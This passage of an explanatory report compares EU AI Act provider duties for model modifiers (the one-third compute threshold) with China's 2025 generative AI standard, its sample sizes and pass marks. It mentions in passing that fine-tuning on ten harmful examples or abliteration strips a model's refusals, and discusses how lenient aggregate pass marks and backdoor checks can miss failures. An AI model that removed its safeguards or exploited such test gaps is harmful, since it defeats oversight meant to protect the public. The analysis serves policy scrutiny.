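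Article 15 of the act requires something close to the missing statistics. Hosts, except small companies, must publish regular reports that include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. A single error rate would have the same weakness as Apple's 15% figure from 2015, because it can combine missed violations with wrongful removals. No public measurement yet shows whether the act has led platforms to remove more harmful customized models or restore more acceptable ones.

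### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, among other duties, to document the model and publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's guidelines on these duties (2025) address when someone who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider.

The test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission generally presumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Someone who can't find or estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold instead, which the law firm Freshfields gives as a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic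 risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near this. A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of word-pieces the model processes in training. Fine-tuning usually leaves N unchanged, so the comparison depends only on D. If the base model was trained on 15 trillion word-pieces, the threshold is 5 trillion. A customer who fine-tunes it on 10 million is below the threshold by a factor of 500,000.

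The threshold also has little to do with safety. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to undo much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training, and abliteration removes a model's refusals with very little compute. Someone who published the resulting model would stay far below the one-third threshold.

It is less clear whether such a person could become a provider anyway. Technology's Legal Edge describes a case-by-case assessment in which the compute figure is a presumption, so the Commission could in principle argue that removing all safeguards significantly changes a model's systemic risk. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. On that reading, the provider duties cover almost none of the models in the studies of uncensored models on Hugging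 Face.

Other parts of the act regulate AI systems by their use, so a company that fine-tunes a model to screen job applicants can have duties however little computing it used. Few current modifications are likely to reach the threshold, according to the guidelines, so there may be almost no outcomes to measure.

### China's sampling and pass marks

China's standard is much more specific. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and supports the country's system for filing and registering generative AI services, mainly those that can influence public opinion or mobilize people. The table lists its reference tests for training data and models.

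| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions, judged by people and by software | 1,000 questions each | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

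The last two rows are unusual because they limit both kinds of error, so a provider can't pass by making its model refuse everything. The limit on refusals applies to questions on subjects including China's political system, history and culture, which the authorities evidently don't want models to avoid altogether.

The 90% mark is lenient. A model can give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still pass. The questions cover 31 risks, including inciting subversion of the state, promoting terrorism, discrimination, and violations of trade secrets and privacy, and the mark applies to all of them combined. A privacy category could supply as few as 20 of the 2,000 questions in the smallest permitted question bank, or about ten in a sample of 1,000. A model that failed all ten would lose one percentage point. OpenAI's tests of fine-tuned models avoid this problem by setting a separate threshold for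 each category.

On the smaller tests, a model that refuses only 93% of the questions it should refuse would still reach the 95% mark by chance about one time in ten.

The standard covers an ordinary fine-tuned model if someone uses it to offer a service to the Chinese public. The Standardization Administration of China counts individuals as providers, includes services that other software calls, and treats data used to optimize a model after its initial training as training data. It sets no compute threshold. It is less clear that someone who uploads weights without running a service would count as a provider.

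After approval, the standard still requires providers to monitor what users enter, suspend service to those who repeatedly enter illegal material, and reassess the model after important updates. Providers must also check regularly for backdoors. However, the assessor only reviews whether the provider has a method and records of using it, so a method that never finds anything could pass.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which published an English translation, doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly (CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025)). It gives no figures on how many services have failed the tests or whether those that passed cause less harm. Providers must update their test questions at least monthly and keep records of each reassessment, so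 the regulator could collect the data to find out.
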